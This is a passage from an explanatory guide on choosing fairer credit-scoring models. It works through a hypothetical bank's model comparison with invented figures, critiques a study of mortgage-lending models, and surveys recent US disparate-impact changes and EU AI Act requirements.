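The guides disagree about what the fourth step can achieve. Barr and colleagues mention exceptions but treat the trade-off between fairness and accuracy as close to universal. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies needn't choose between the two, because many models can be about equally accurate and differ in fairness. The bank can find out which is true of its own data only by training a varied set of models. It compares five, and all the figures are invented:

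| Candidate | Accuracy | Good borrowers approved, group A | Good borrowers approved, group B | Loans to group B that default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current scorecard | 82.4% | 90% | 78% | 11.4% |
| Tree model | 83.6% | 92% | 74% | 10.5% |
| Tree model with a fairness penalty | 83.3% | 90% | 84% | 12.5% |
| Neural network | 83.2% | 90% | 85% | 13.0% |
| Scorecard adjusted for equal rates | 78.1% | 80% | 80% | 11.8% |

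The plain tree model is the most accurate, but it approves only 74% of the good borrowers in group B, so the bank drops it. The adjusted scorecard closes the gap completely, but mostly by refusing good borrowers in group A, which is levelling down. It also fails the accuracy limit.

The other three go on to the behaviour tests. Popoola and Sheppard propose a six-step audit of explanations, which starts with automated measures and ends with a check that people can interpret the explanations. It covers three sources of unfairness: data that represent some groups poorly, explanation methods that describe the model badly, and advice that some groups can't act on. As an example of the last, a bank might accurately tell every refused applicant that working more hours would help, but someone caring for a disabled child may be unable to do so.

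Small subgroups make such audits noisy. Popoola and Sheppard have a method that pulls a small subgroup's score towards the average:

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\bar{S}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n+\lambda},$$

where $S$ is the subgroup's own score, $\bar{S}$ the average, $n$ the number of people in the subgroup and $\lambda$ a setting that the auditor chooses. With $\lambda = 50$, a subgroup of 10 people keeps only a sixth of its difference from the average. This prevents false alarms, but it can also hide real mistreatment of a small subgroup, so an auditor should publish the raw scores too.

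In the bank's case, a simpler test is decisive. Only the neural network uses the text box where applicants explain what the loan is for. The testers take 1,000 borderline applications and change a relative's name in that box from one typical of group A to one typical of group B. The network changes its decision in 41 cases, and in 36 of those it refuses the version with the group B name. It fails the test, even though it had the best figures for group B.

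The other two models pass automatically because they don't take names as input. Passing this way is weak evidence of fairness, so the testers also check whether part-time work counts equally against otherwise similar applicants from both groups. They find no clear difference.

### Choosing, confirming and monitoring

Two candidates are left. The penalised tree model does better under the rule, approving 84% of the good borrowers in group B compared with the scorecard's 78%. On the test data, 90 more good borrowers in group B get a loan with the tree model. Defaults rise by 30 in group B and fall by 32 in group A.

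The bank then tests this one model on 10,000 new applicants. The model approves 82% of the good borrowers in group B, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 84%. This is slightly lower than before, as expected of a model chosen for its high score, but still well above the minimum. If the model had failed, the bank would have needed another fresh sample before accepting a different one.

The record should include the chosen model's scores, the rejected candidates, the limits and who set them. A team following TRIPOD+AI reports performance in key subgroups, with confidence intervals, and explains why it used any fairness method. A later reader of the bank's record could see that the bank gave up 0.3 points of accuracy, and why.

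Sources differ on what happens once a model is in use. According to Barr and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report on bias, treats bias as flowing one way, from people's assumptions through data and engineering into the system. Much of the scientific literature describes a loop, in which the system's decisions also shape the next round of data. The loop describes lending better, because if the new model wrongly refuses some type of borrower, the bank will never see the mistake in its own data.

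The bank could therefore approve a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off and see whether they repay. This would cost some money and leave some people with debt they can't repay, so the loans should be small. The bank should also track approvals and defaults by group each quarter, and decide in advance what change would trigger a review.

### Disparate impact and the less discriminatory alternative

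US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma or test scores for jobs that people could do well without them.

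Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, summarises the three steps that employment cases have followed. First, the worker shows that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

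The third step matters most for choosing models. Suppose the bank had adopted the plain tree model, which approves 62% of all applicants in group B and 81% in group A, a ratio of 0.76. Under the four-fifths rule, a traditional rule of thumb in employment, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. (Barr and colleagues describe the rule as a limit of 20% on the difference between the groups, but it applies to the ratio. Selection rates of 10% and 5% differ by only five points, but their ratio is 0.50, far below the threshold.) The penalised model has a ratio of 0.90, so a critic could present it as the alternative the bank should have used.

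According to Samad and colleagues, some legal scholars argue that companies therefore have a duty to search for such models. The three-step test doesn't quite impose this duty, since it requires the worker to find the alternative. But a company that never looks for one risks somebody else finding it.

### A search among lending models

Samad and colleagues, most of whom work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, tested a version of the search that takes less computation. They compared five types of model with standard settings, whereas most earlier methods tune one type many times. Their data were records of US mortgage applications from 2021. The table shows the gaps between Black and white applicants, in percentage points. A "positive" here is a denial.

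| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 3 |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the most accurate model, at about 67%. It also had by far the largest gaps in error rates and by far the smallest gap in precision.

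They then imagined a single lender with a billion dollars to lend, and compared the expected value of its loans with the share of Black applicants it would deny. The random forest without race as an input produced the most valuable loans but denied more Black applicants. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature as separate evidence, denied the fewest with race as an input. Adding race reduced denials of Black applicants in three of the five models.

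These results are weaker evidence about discrimination than the paper's title suggests. The data show only whether a lender approved the loan, so Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved loan was repaid and every refused one would have defaulted. A model therefore counts as accurate if it copies past lenders' decisions, including any prejudice in them. Samad and colleagues also didn't compare the denial rates for Black and white applicants, so a model that was more lenient to everybody would have looked less discriminatory. A US lender could hardly use the models that take race as an input, because making credit decisions by race is disparate treatment.

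They also seem to have misunderstood what "positive" means. The random forest's false positive rate was 43 points lower for white applicants. They read this as a disadvantage for white applicants and contrast it with the model's many denials of Black applicants. But if a positive is a denial, the lower rate means white applicants were wrongly refused less often. The two findings then agree, and they no longer support the claim that fairness measures hid what was happening.

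The study does support trying several types of model before tuning one. This takes little time, and the differences can be large.

### What has changed in the US since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Executive Order 14281). Several have since acted on the order.

In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and reversed a position that regulators had held since 1977. The CFPB reasons that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims where a law mentions the effects of an action, as the employment law does when it refers to practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and that the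 credit law has no such phrase. Opponents replied that a 1976 Senate report told courts they could consider the effects of a creditor's practices and referred them to *Griggs*. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the new reading.

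Courts may soon have to decide, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Whatever the outcome, mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, a separate law under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in 2015.

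In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised in June that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines are unconstitutional. The office would limit disparate impact to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. According to Knappenberger, it would also require any alternative to be equally effective for the employer.

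A small difference in accuracy could decide a case under that standard. On the bank's test data, the penalised model makes 28 more mistakes than the plain one among 10,000 applicants. The penalised model is a strong alternative if "comparable" performance is enough, but if the law requires equal performance, a company could reject it over those 28 mistakes, even though a gap that small might disappear in another sample.

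The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a new law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Workers can still sue, but the EEOC is retreating. On 30 June it withdrew two documents that were almost 40 years old, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports. It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate impact too, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

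Some states are going the other way. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover lending and housing as well as jobs. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they didn't intend it. Under California's employment regulations, whether a company tested its automated system for bias is relevant to a discrimination claim. The student lender Earnest agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general accused it of failing to test its lending models for disparate impact. A company that operates nationally therefore has good reason to keep searching for fairer models, even if no federal agency asks it to.

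### Can a team use race to choose a model?

The search requires comparing results by race or sex, which creates a legal problem. A model that uses an applicant's race to produce its answer treats people differently by race. It is less clear how the law applies when a team picks a race-blind model because of its results for each race.

On one reading, this is allowed because the model applies the same rule to every applicant and nobody looks at an individual's race when deciding about that person. Disparate-impact law would be hard to apply otherwise, since employers are expected to notice unequal results and consider alternatives. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court said that employers may consider how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity, as long as they do so before people take it.

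On the other reading, choosing a model for its racial results is a decision based on race, even if the model itself doesn't use race. *Ricci* also supports this reading. New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates, and the Court ruled that this was illegal without strong evidence that using the results would have broken the law. The Office of Legal Counsel similarly objects that the EEOC's guidelines push employers into race-based decisions. Supporters of the credit rule told the CFPB that lenders were under the same pressure. Opponents answered that the Bureau had given no examples of this happening.

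The first reading fits model selection better, because the firefighters had already taken the exam, while the bank's applicants have not yet received a score. Choosing between models trained without any group information carries the least legal risk. The bank's chosen model would be easier to challenge, because its fairness penalty uses each past applicant's group in training. Separate cut-offs for each group are the riskiest, and federal employment law expressly forbids them on job tests when the groups differ by race or sex. A US lender in the bank's position should get legal advice before training its candidate models, because the advice may determine which ones it can use.

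A team also needs data on which groups people belong to. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally can't ask applicants about their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep doing this to check their own results.

### What the EU asks

The EU's AI Act requires more of the developer before a model is used. It classes most systems for credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk. Their providers must use data that adequately represent the people concerned, examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The systems must also be appropriately accurate, and providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions.

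Barr and colleagues note that the Act defines neither bias nor fairness. The Act does require the technical documentation and the instructions to describe the system's performance for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used. It sets no maximum gap between groups and no rule for weighing accuracy against fairness, so a team has to set its own limits, as the bank did. European standards bodies are writing more detailed guidance.

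The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Existing European equality law already applies. Under its rules on indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact, an employer or lender has to justify a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

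European privacy law makes testing for bias harder because it gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not to data on sex or age. As an exception, the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, keep it secure, avoid passing it on to others and record why they needed it.

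They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This makes the tenth step harder, because a bank that has deleted its applicants' ethnicity data can't check a year later whether the gap has come back. To make that check, the bank would have to justify keeping the data for longer or collect ethnicity data from a new sample of applicants.
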